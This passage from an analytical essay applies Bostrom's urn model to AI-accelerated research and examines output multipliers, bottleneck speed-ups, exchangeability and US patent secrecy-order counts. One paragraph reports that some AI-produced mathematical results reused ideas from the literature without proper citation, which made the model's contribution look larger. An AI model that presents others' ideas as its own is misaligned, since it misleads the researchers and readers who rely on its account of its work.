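If the gross multiplier is 3 and half of the extra output is repeated, the net multiplier is 2. If the gross multiplier is 10 and nine-tenths of the extra output is repeated, the net multiplier is 1.9. A large increase in output can therefore add fewer draws than a much smaller increase with less repetition.

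Counting the October release by family instead of by manuscript reduces the count by 48%, from 722 to 372. This repetition within one project is easy to see because OpenAI sorted the manuscripts itself. Repetition between projects is harder to find. thezvi quotes a user who says his own agents, running on publicly available models, had solved some of the same problems earlier. If he is right, each of those problems counts as two discoveries by effort and one by result.

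AI systems can also repeat human ideas without acknowledging them. OpenAI published ten other mathematical results in August 2026. According to Scientific American, experts found that two of the most exciting ones used ideas from the recent literature without properly citing them. The theorems could still be new, so this reduces the number of new ideas but not the number of results. The inadequate citation also makes the model's contribution look bigger than it was.

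A thousand copies of one AI model may repeat each other's work more than a thousand mathematicians would. The copies share the same training, so they may well try the same approaches in the same order, whereas the mathematicians went to different universities and have read different books. Giving the copies different problems, as OpenAI did in October, avoids much of this repetition, but asking them all for a promising research idea would not.

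### The multipliers together

The table below omits research effort because its figures are forecasts, such as the 25-fold yearly growth in AI effort that MacAskill and Moorhouse project. None of the multipliers is reduced to account for duplicates.

| Unit | Study | Period | Multiplier | What the figure leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Papers | Hao and colleagues | Several eras of AI tools | 3.02 per scientist who uses AI | How much these scientists would have published without AI |
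| Papers | Kusumegi and colleagues | Before and after each author adopted language models | 1.24 to 1.89 per adopter | The weaker content of many of the papers |
| Top mathematical results | AI ranking in thezvi | Three years to October 2026 | About 8 | Every other field, and what people would have solved later |
| Code commits | Demirer and colleagues | Three generations of tools, to May 2026 | 1.4, then 2.4, then 2.8 | Whether anyone finishes the software |
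| Inventions (software releases) | Demirer and colleagues | To May 2026 | 1.3 | Whether the release does anything new |
| Software in use | Demirer and colleagues | To May 2026 | 1 | Programs that matter although few people use them |
| Capabilities | No direct measurement | – | Unknown | – |
| Design spaces (breadth of topics) | Hao and colleagues | Several eras of AI tools | Below 1 | Fields that nobody has recognized yet |

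The multiplier generally falls as the unit gets closer to something people can use. Mathematics is the exception, perhaps because a proof is a finished product as soon as it is correct.

### Production and progress

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that more production does not necessarily mean more progress. The software figures fit this argument well, since programmers produced far more code but people used no more software. The finding that language models lead to well-written papers with little substance fits it too.

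Their argument might even apply to correct results. A theorem is of little use until other people understand it and build on it, and mathematicians can read only so many papers. Hindustan Times describes a meeting at the Royal Society in October 2026 where leading mathematicians complained that AI companies had flooded the field with almost impenetrable papers, creating a risk of needless errors and an illusion of progress. Infobae reports that a colleague of the mathematician Melissa Lee could not follow the manuscript on one of his favourite problems. If progress is limited by how much mathematicians can read, another 722 manuscripts will mostly add to the backlog of unread papers.

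One objection is that these figures all come from a period when AI was helping researchers, so they are weak evidence about systems that replace them. Human reading is a bottleneck only if the work still has to be read by people. Aaronson mentions the possibility of leaving the understanding and the applications to AI models too, though he would rather keep people at the centre.

The October release is some evidence for the reply. thezvi reports that most of the results came from a single prompt, which left little for a human collaborator to do. Infobae reports that several mathematicians suspect the model chose some of the problems, because the questions were so specific or ran against what experts believed. But people still had to find the consequences of the sign error, read the proofs and work out which ones mattered. The economist Joshua Gans, quoted by thezvi, thinks it is not yet proven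 that AI is better than people at making conjectures or at final verification.

### A model of bottlenecks

Benjamin Jones (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development*, offers a way to test both arguments. (He is not the Charles Jones whose model of recipes appeared earlier.) He treats research as a large set of tasks, some done by machines and the rest by people. A number θ determines how badly slow tasks hold back the rest. If θ is 1, the tasks add up and there are no bottlenecks. If θ is −1, progress depends on the harmonic mean, an average in which the lowest values count most.

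The ordinary average and the harmonic mean can differ greatly. If two equally important tasks each start with an output of 1 and the output of one becomes infinite, the ordinary average also becomes infinite. The harmonic mean rises only from 1 to 2, because the other task's output is still 1.

Benjamin Jones uses θ = −1 for most of his examples. He cites estimates from hundreds of scientific and technological fields, with a median of about −1, although that work compared teams of people, not machines. He also points out that a computer can take a minute to invert a matrix that would take him a lifetime by hand, yet economics has not sped up nearly as much.

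Suppose a third of research spending goes on machines and other equipment and two-thirds on people, which is roughly the split in official statistics. If the machines became infinitely good at the tasks they already do, a third of the delay would disappear, making progress 1.5 times as fast. A third of the budget would also be freed for the human tasks, which gives another factor of 1.5. Progress would then be 2.25 times as fast, which is the most that improving the machines at these tasks can achieve.

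In general, with θ = −1,

greatest possible speed-up = 1 / (h × L)²

L is the share of research spending that initially goes to people, here two-thirds, and h is the share of today's human tasks that people still do. The table gives the limit for several values of h.

| What infinitely good AI does | Greatest possible speed-up |
|---|---|
| Half of the tasks that machines do today | 1.44 |
| All of the tasks that machines do today | 2.25 |
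| Those, plus 25% of today's human tasks | 4 |
| Those, plus 50% of today's human tasks | 9 |
| Those, plus 90% of today's human tasks | 225 |

(The figure of 1.44 assumes that the other half consists of things like telescopes and particle accelerators, which a cleverer computer doesn't improve.)

To make progress ten times as fast, AI has to take over at least a little more than half of the tasks human researchers do now, and at that minimum it would have to be infinitely productive. At 60% of the tasks, it would need to be about 100 times as productive as today's machines, and at 80%, about 10 times. Benjamin Jones concludes that taking over more tasks matters more than becoming much better at a few.

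Software may have tighter bottlenecks than this. Demirer and colleagues estimate the elasticity of substitution between AI and human effort, which measures how easily one can replace the other, at only 0.25. This corresponds to a θ of −3, which lowers the limit from 2.25 to about 1.7. The comparison is rough because the two studies divide up the work differently, but a 30% increase in releases is what we would expect when people still do many of the steps.

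The model partly supports the reply to Narayanan and Kapoor, because the greatest possible speed-up rises from 2.25 to 225 as AI takes over 90% of the human tasks, with no change in the strength of the bottlenecks. A multiplier of 1.3 today could therefore be followed by a very large one, so it is a poor basis for a straight-line forecast. In the same model, though, a data centre full of geniuses gives a disappointing speed-up if people still have to do most of the work. A system that writes excellent papers would not replace a researcher if it couldn't choose questions, run experiments or check results.

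It also suggests that fields will speed up at very different times. Thinking makes up nearly all the tasks in pure mathematics or software design, but experiments make up a large share in drug development or particle physics, where even superintelligent systems might speed up progress only modestly. For someone worried mainly about engineered viruses, how much laboratory work AI can take over therefore matters more than the mathematics results.

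The model probably understates AI's effect by assuming a fixed list of tasks. AI might find a way to skip the slow ones, since a reliable prediction can sometimes replace an experiment. The model probably also overstates the effect, because it calculates only the initial speed-up from a fixed budget. If ideas get harder to find as technology advances, that speed-up later shrinks unless research spending grows.

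### From multipliers to risk

If each year counts as one draw, the coming century adds 100 draws to a record of 250 years without a black ball, so the ratio r of future to past draws is 0.4. The chance of at least one black ball in the coming century is r/(1 + r). If AI multiplies all of that century's draws by the same factor, r rises by that factor.

| Multiplier | A case with roughly this multiplier | r | Chance of a black ball in the century |
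|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Software in use | 0.4 | 29% |
| 1.3 | Software releases | 0.52 | 34% |
| 3 | Papers per scientist who uses AI | 1.2 | 55% |
| 10 | Tenfold progress in the bottleneck model | 4 | 80% |

These percentages only illustrate the effect of the multiplier. They depend on every draw having the same hazard, with or without AI, and on the uniform prior that made the starting figure of 29% so high. They also use the same past record for every row, although papers and software releases have grown at their own rates and would each start from a different r.

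Within those limits, the estimate differs by 21 percentage points depending on whether one counts releases or papers, but the existence of AI doesn't change it for someone who counts only the software people use.

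## Whether any unit keeps the hazard per draw stable

The hazard per draw in these estimates comes from past draws, so it applies to future draws only if it stays the same as technology advances and if AI systems' draws are as dangerous, on average, as people's.

The hazard per draw can stay stable even if some draws are more dangerous than others. A paper on medieval poetry and a paper on smallpox can each count as one draw, as long as the mix of topics stays about the same. The hazard per paper falls if AI mostly adds papers on poetry and rises if it mostly adds papers on smallpox.

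### Exchangeable draws

Laplace's rule doesn't need the hazard to be a fixed physical quantity. It needs only exchangeable draws, meaning that their joint probability doesn't depend on their order. Write 0 for a clean draw and 1 for a black ball. With three draws, exchangeability requires

P(1, 0, 0) = P(0, 1, 0) = P(0, 0, 1)

and the same for every other set of results. *Struggling with de Finetti's Representation Theorem* explains the idea with coin tosses. Suppose somebody relabels the tosses, so that the first is now number five and the second is number 21. If this wouldn't change your uncertainty about the results, you regard the tosses as exchangeable.

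The Italian mathematician Bruno de Finetti proved that exchangeable draws behave like tosses of a single coin with an unknown bias. Imperial College London's *The De Finetti 0-1 Representation Theorem* sets out the result for sequences of zeros and ones. If the sequence can continue forever and every finite part of it is exchangeable, there is a probability distribution Q over possible hazards p such that

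P(x₁, …, xₙ) = ∫ pˢ (1 − p)ⁿ⁻ˢ dQ(p)

where s is the number of black balls among the n draws. In the words of Poirier (2010), in *Exchangeability, Representation Theorems, and Subjectivity*, such beliefs are "mixtures of independent coin tossing experiments". Laplace's rule is the case where Q is uniform.

So anyone who regards the draws as exchangeable can calculate as if there were one constant hazard, even if they don't believe one exists. But the theorem gives no reason to regard the draws as exchangeable.

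De Finetti's theorem also needs a sequence that could go on forever. If an urn holds one black ball and one white, and both are drawn without replacement, each order has a probability of 1/2, so the two draws are exchangeable. But no coin or mixture of coins matches them, because any coin that sometimes gives black would sometimes give black twice, which this urn never does. McGill University's *The de Finetti Representation Theorem* (2023) therefore defines finite and infinite exchangeability separately. For a small number of draws from a very large urn, the difference hardly matters.

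Bostrom's tubular urn is a much bigger problem. If it holds two white balls above a black one, they can only come out in the order white, white, black, so P(0, 0, 1) is 1 and P(1, 0, 0) is 0. Likewise, if we swapped the labels on the flint axe and the engineered virus, most people would want to change their estimate of which draw was dangerous.

Draws can still be exchangeable within groups, which statisticians call partial exchangeability. Each group then has its own hazard per draw, and a run of safe draws in one group is evidence about another only to the extent that we expect their hazards to be similar.

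For AI, how we group draws can matter more than the data. Suppose people have made 250 clean draws and AI systems have made two. If we put all 252 in one group, Laplace's rule gives a hazard of 1 in 254 for the next AI draw. If we treat AI draws as a separate group and ignore the human ones, it gives 1 in 4. Neither estimate is very sensible. AI systems work on much the same problems as people, so the human record should count for something, but deciding how much takes a judgment about AI that we can't derive from the record.

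### Two units whose ratio changes

Two units with different multipliers can't both keep a constant hazard, as the accounting identity showed. The general proof is short. Let H be the total hazard in some period, and suppose that people make a draws in that period if we count in one unit and b draws if we count in another. The average hazards are

h₁ = H/a and h₂ = H/b

Dividing one by the other gives

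h₁/h₂ = b/a

If b/a changes while the hazard is above zero, at most one of the two units has a constant hazard per draw, because two constant hazards would make h₁/h₂, and therefore b/a, constant.

For example, suppose opening a new field takes 1,000 papers at first and 4,000 later. The hazard is initially one in a million per paper, or 0.1% per field.

| Period | Papers per field | Hazard per paper | Hazard per field |
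|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 1,000 | 1 in 1 million | 0.1% |
| Later, if the hazard per paper is constant | 4,000 | 1 in 1 million | 0.4% |
| Later, if the hazard per field is constant | 4,000 | 1 in 4 million | 0.1% |
| Later, if half the early hazard came from each | 4,000 | 1 in 1.6 million | 0.25% |

In the last row, each paper carries a hazard of one in two million, and opening a field carries a separate hazard of 0.05%. Neither the hazard per paper nor the hazard per field is stable, even though the rule that sets the danger is simple and never changes. So the proof allows at most one stable unit, and the list may well contain none.

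The ratios between real units have changed a great deal. The number of papers for each highly disruptive one rose perhaps 24-fold between 1945 and 2010. AI can change a ratio much faster. With the newest coding agents, commits per release more than doubled, so if the hazard per release didn't change, the hazard per commit fell by more than half.

### A unit that is stable by definition

Defining a draw as the amount of discovery that carries a 0.1% chance of a black ball always keeps the hazard per draw constant. A quiet decade might then contain one draw, and an afternoon of dangerous laboratory work might contain five.

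Statisticians use the same device to simplify calculations. If λ(t) is the hazard rate at time t, they add it up to get the total hazard so far,

Λ(t) = ∫ λ(s) ds, from 0 to t

and then use Λ in place of ordinary time. Measured this way, any hazard rate is constant, however wildly it varied on the calendar.

We can't use the unit to predict the hazard, because we have to know the hazard before we can count the draws. To tell whether 2026 contained one draw or ten, for example, we would need to know whether the hazard that year was about 0.1% or 1%.

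A similar unit, the micromort, works well in medicine and insurance. It is a one-in-a-million chance of dying, and people use it to compare the risks of surgery and skydiving. Statisticians can estimate how many micromorts an operation or a jump carries because many patients and skydivers have died. They can't make the same kind of estimate for a year of research because they have no record of destroyed civilizations.

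This is why arguing that some stable unit of discovery must exist proves nothing. One does exist, but it would be useful only if we could count it without knowing the hazard.

### How much a clean record rules out

Even without a prior, a clean record puts an upper bound on a constant hazard p. The 95% confidence bound is the value of p at which n independent draws would all be clean only 5% of the time.

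(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p ≈ 3/n

The 3 in 3/n comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is −2.996. If the hazard per draw were above 3/n, a clean record over n draws would have had less than a 5% chance of occurring. The record is compatible with any lower hazard, including zero. The bound does not account for selection effects.

By the same reasoning, if the future-to-past ratio is r and the hazard stays constant, the chance of a black ball in the period ahead is at most 1 − 0.05ʳ.

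| Unit | Clean draws | Upper bound per draw | Period ahead | Upper bound for the period |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Years | 250 | 1.2% | A century | 70% |
| General purpose technologies, at seven a century | 24 | about 12% | A century | 58% |
| Papers, with output growing 5% a year | 49 million | 1 in 16 million | A decade | 85% |

Even the tiny bound per paper is compatible with near-certain disaster, because people will write so many papers. These bounds are upper limits, not estimates, but they show that a clean record rules out little even if the hazard is stable.

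We can't use the record to test that assumption either, because the chance of a clean record depends only on the total hazard over the whole period, not on when the hazard was high. The next table compares three histories of the last 250 years with the same total hazard.

| Yearly hazard over the last 250 years | Yearly hazard now | Chance of a clean record | Chance of a black ball in the next century |
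|---|---|---|---|
| Constant | 0.1% | 78% | about 10% |
| Rising tenfold each century | 0.58% | 78% | about 90% |
| Falling tenfold each century | 0.002% | 78% | about 0.07% |

(The last column assumes that each trend continues.)

All three predict the clean record equally well, so it gives no reason to prefer one. If there had been twenty disasters, we could check whether they came early or late, but with no disasters there are no dates to compare.

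Harling (2020), in *A toy model for technological existential risk*, suggests that black balls might lie further down the urn. He points out that if we wouldn't expect to find many early in history, we can't infer much from not having found any. He wasn't sure whether allowing for this would raise or lower his estimates.

*Enlightenment Values in a Vulnerable World* claims that people can't determine statistically whether Bostrom's hypothesis is true until they draw a black ball or empty the urn. It is even harder to tell whether the hazard per draw is stable, because one black ball would show that the urn had held one, but the date of that one draw would be almost no evidence of whether the hazard had been rising.

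### Patent secrecy orders

Harling also noted that, besides the number of clean draws, we know what the past technologies were and have some sense of how hard it is to cause devastation with them. We could use this knowledge to count lesser dangers, which are common enough to have a trend. If inventions that could kill a thousand people are becoming more common per patent, perhaps black balls are too.

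The United States has kept one such count for decades. Under the Invention Secrecy Act of 1951, a government agency can stop an inventor from disclosing a patent application if it decides disclosure would be "detrimental to the national security". The patent office then withholds the patent until the agency lifts the secrecy order.

For many years the number of new orders rose and fell without a clear trend. The Federation of American Scientists (FAS), a policy research group that obtains the figures from the patent office, counted 108 in the 2006 fiscal year. *Invention Secrecy Up Slightly in 2008* (Aftergood, 2008) reported 68 in 2008. FAS (2011) then reported 143, the most since 1998, and FAS (2013) reported 139.

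The table gives later counts from the Federation of American Scientists' reports for 2015 to 2018 and from its *Invention Secrecy Activity* for 2020 to 2024. The numbers of applications come from StatNano's *Published patent applications in USPTO*.

| Year | New secrecy orders | Published applications | Orders per 100,000 applications |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2015 | 95 | 382,483 | 25 |
| 2016 | 121 | 381,792 | 32 |
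| 2017 | 132 | 374,731 | 35 |
| 2018 | 85 | 376,609 | 23 |
| 2020 | 45 | 413,535 | 11 |
| 2021 | 61 | 410,297 | 15 |
| 2022 | 87 | 418,119 | 21 |
| 2023 | 125 | 418,249 | 30 |
| 2024 | 356 | 430,778 | 83 |

The rates are rough because the orders are for fiscal years and the applications for calendar years, applications usually appear many months after filing, and secret ones don't appear at all. The count of applications also depends on the definition. The USPTO, the American patent office, reported 594,143 utility patent filings in the 2023 fiscal year. Using this wider count would lower that year's rate from 30 to 21. Squires (2026), in *Oversight of the U.S. Patent and Trademark Office*, gives a narrower count of 475,233 new filings in 2025, up 2% on the year before. That implies about 466,000 in 2024, which would make that year's rate 76 instead of 83.

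None of these corrections explains the rise. Between 2020 and 2024, published applications increased by 4% and secrecy orders increased almost eightfold. At the 2020 rate per application, there would have been 47 new orders in 2024 instead of 356.

There are good reasons to think the orders mostly follow government policy and don't each mark an equally dangerous invention, so they are not strong evidence that the hazard per patent is unstable.

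The agencies decide what to look for and keep the criteria secret. Nestor (2026), in *Dubiously Constitutional, Partially Obsolete*, explains that the patent office screens applications against a classified list of subjects. The most recent readable version dates from 1971 and includes chemical warfare agents, but also solar generators and inflatable rafts. If the agencies added a subject to the current list, the number of orders could rise without any change in what people invent.

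National security also differs from danger to civilization. A quieter submarine might well deserve a secrecy order, although it could never kill 15% of the world's population. An easy way to make a plague from ordinary supplies would not be counted if its discoverer posted it online instead of applying for a patent.

Most of the orders apply to inventions by the government or its contractors, as Nestor notes, so the count rises when the military files more patents. Nearly all of the increase between 2023 and 2024 came from three sponsors. The Navy went from 55 new orders to 168, the Air Force from 43 to 113, and the Defense Technology Security Administration, which controls exports of military technology, from 2 to 46. The type of order used for classified information rose from 8 to 94.

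Meanwhile, orders on private inventors went from 21 in 2020 and 29 in 2021 to 1 in 2022, 25 in 2023 and none in 2024. If the average were a steady 15 orders a year, a year with one or none would occur about once in 200,000 years, but there were two in these five. A change in how agencies issue or classify the orders is far more likely than private inventors having no dangerous ideas in 2024 and almost none in 2022.

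The jump in the total may not have lasted either. The total grew by 316 in the 2024 fiscal year. *Your patent sucks* (Hansen, 2026), a video by a patent attorney, puts the number of orders in force at 6,543, only 72 more than at the end of that year.

The end of the Second World War is an even clearer case of policy changing the count. The patent office lifted more than 6,500 wartime orders, although the inventions were just as destructive as before.

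### Dual-use review

Some journals and funders carry out dual-use review, checking whether research meant to do good could also help somebody do harm. Reviewers might flag a study that makes a virus spread more easily, even if it is meant to help design a better vaccine. The share of manuscripts or grants they flag measures the hazard we care about more closely than a count of secrecy orders does, because reviewers look for the potential to cause mass harm rather than for military advantage.

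However, the share depends just as much on the rules. The American government's 2012 policy covered 15 pathogens and toxins and seven kinds of experiment. Suppose reviewers flag 20 of 10,000 grant applications under a list like that, and 60 of 10,000 the next year under a longer one. The flagged share has tripled, from 0.2% to 0.6%, even if scientists proposed the same experiments in both years.

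The share can also fall for reasons unrelated to danger. Scientists who know the rules may avoid proposing listed experiments or may describe them differently. If AI doubles the number of manuscripts and a journal doesn't hire more reviewers, each manuscript gets half as much attention, and reviewers may miss more of the dangerous ones.

Even a perfect count of lesser dangers might not track the frequency of black balls. Suppose each tenfold increase in deaths makes an invention ten times rarer, so that inventions able to kill a million people are a thousandth as common as inventions able to kill a thousand. If technology changes so that each tenfold increase makes an invention only five times rarer, million-death inventions become 1/125 as common as thousand-death ones. If the number of thousand-death inventions stays the same, million-death inventions are then eight times as common as before,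 but a reviewer who counted only the smaller dangers would see no increase.

### Which past cases to count

Philosophers call part of this difficulty the reference class problem. The nineteenth-century logician John Venn imagined that living in Madeira harms nine out of ten Englishmen but helps nine out of ten people with tuberculosis. An Englishman with tuberculosis belongs to both groups, so whether Madeira seems likely to help or harm him depends on which group we use to estimate his chances.

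An AI-designed enzyme likewise belongs to several groups. It is an invention, a product of biotechnology, and one of the first few proteins designed by a particular AI system. The narrowest group is the most relevant, but because it is small, a clean record puts only a loose limit on the hazard. A clean record of 49 million papers limits the hazard to 1 in 16 million per paper, while one of 300 AI-designed enzymes limits it only to about 1% per enzyme.

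Insurance companies face this problem too, and they still set reasonable prices. They can count the deaths among English tuberculosis patients in Madeira, then check whether a narrower or broader group would have predicted those deaths better. No group of draws has included a black ball, so nobody can check which group predicts black balls best.

The philosopher Nelson Goodman raised a deeper version of the problem in *Fact, Fiction, and Forecast* (1955). He defined "grue" to cover green things that people examine before a certain future date and blue things that they don't examine before then. Every emerald examined so far is both green and grue, so the evidence fits both "all emeralds are green" and "all emeralds are grue." But the first predicts that emeralds first examined after the date will be green, while the second predicts that they will be blue.

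A unit of discovery can work the same way. A "quire" could be defined as one paper before 2027 and 1,000 papers from 2027 onward. Every paper so far has been a quire, so papers and quires have the same clean record. If the hazard has been one in a billion for either unit, five million papers in 2027 would carry a total risk of 0.5% with a constant hazard per paper, but 0.0005% with a constant hazard per quire.

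The date in the quire's definition doesn't by itself make the unit artificial, since somebody who had always counted in quires would need a date to define a paper, as one quire before 2027 and a thousandth of a quire afterwards. The quire might not be artificial, because if AI systems started writing 1,000 papers in 2027 for every discovery that used to take one, counting quires would be the same as counting discoveries.

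Goodman's solution was to prefer "entrenched" terms, meaning those that people have often used to make predictions. "Green" is entrenched and "grue" isn't. This favours papers over quires for predicting how many journals a library will need. It helps much less with black balls, because no unit has a history of successfully predicting them.

The starting probabilities also depend on how we divide up the possibilities. If we know only that a ball is either black or not black, we might give each possibility a probability of 1/2. If the possibilities are white, gray and black, black gets 1/3. Bostrom describes four types of vulnerability, so listing each as a separate kind of black ball, alongside white and gray, would give black 4/6.

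A long clean record doesn't remove this dependence. Laplace's rule works as if we had already seen one imaginary draw of each kind. With k kinds of ball, j of them black, and n clean draws, the chance that the next ball is black is

j / (n + k)

After 250 draws without a black ball, the estimated chance that the next ball is black is 1 in 252 with two kinds of ball, 1 in 253 with three, and 4 in 256, or 1 in 64, with six kinds, four of them black. Splitting black balls into four types therefore raises the estimated risk about fourfold on the same record. There may be good reasons to consider the four types separately, but giving them different names doesn't by itself justify doing so.

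### One field over a few years

A defender of the urn model can accept all this and still use the model on a smaller scale. A rough unit may be good enough within one field over a short period, when methods, equipment and people don't change much.

Suppose a laboratory does 200 experiments a year with a dangerous virus, and a worker accidentally gets infected about once every five years. That is about one infection per 1,000 experiments. If the laboratory plans 400 similar experiments next year, it can reasonably expect about 0.4 infections. Some experiments are riskier than others, but the average still gives a reasonable estimate if the mix of experiments stays much the same.

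A unit can be useful without keeping the hazard per draw perfectly stable. If the hazard drifts by 5% a year, an estimate three years ahead is wrong by about 16%, which hardly matters when nobody knows the hazard to within a factor of ten. Over 30 years, the same drift compounds to a factor of 4.3. AI could make the useful period much shorter. If it changes the hazard per draw by a factor of 1.5 a year, the estimate is off by a factor of 3.4 after three years.

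This is a good defence of the urn for comparing plans. A biosecurity agency choosing between 200 experiments and 400 can sensibly treat the second plan as about twice as dangerous, even if it has no idea how dangerous the first one is. The defence doesn't extend to adding up draws across every field and century, as people do when they use the clean record to estimate the chance of a black ball. It also doesn't provide a way to estimate the hazard itself. The laboratory could estimate its infection rate by counting infections, but it can't estimate the chance of a black ball that way because it has no black balls to count.

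Better data could show whether a unit keeps the hazard per draw stable for lesser dangers. Researchers could take random samples of papers from several decades, remove the dates and names, and ask one panel of experts to rate them by the same written criteria. This would remove the effect of changing policies, although experts might still recognize famous work and rate it with hindsight. The panel would also have to decide whether to judge each discovery against the defences available at the time or those available today.

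The ratings could then help choose between units. Suppose the panel's results imply 10 dangerous discoveries in a period with 100,000 papers and 100 new capabilities, and 20 in a later period with 400,000 papers and 200 new capabilities. The rate per paper halves, from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 20,000, while the rate per capability stays at 1 in 10. That would be evidence for counting capabilities rather than papers, at least in that field and for dangers of that size.

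Researchers could test whether AI changes the hazard by comparing work from the same field and year, done with and without substantial help from AI. This avoids the decades of other changes that separate old papers from new ones. But scientists who use AI may choose different topics, so assigning topics at random would be better still.

The samples would have to be large. If experts rate 1% of ordinary papers as dangerous, researchers would need about 2,300 papers in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a doubling to 2% at the usual 5% significance level. If experts rate only 1 in 10,000 as dangerous, researchers would need about 235,000 papers in each group to have the same chance of detecting a doubling to 2 in 10,000.
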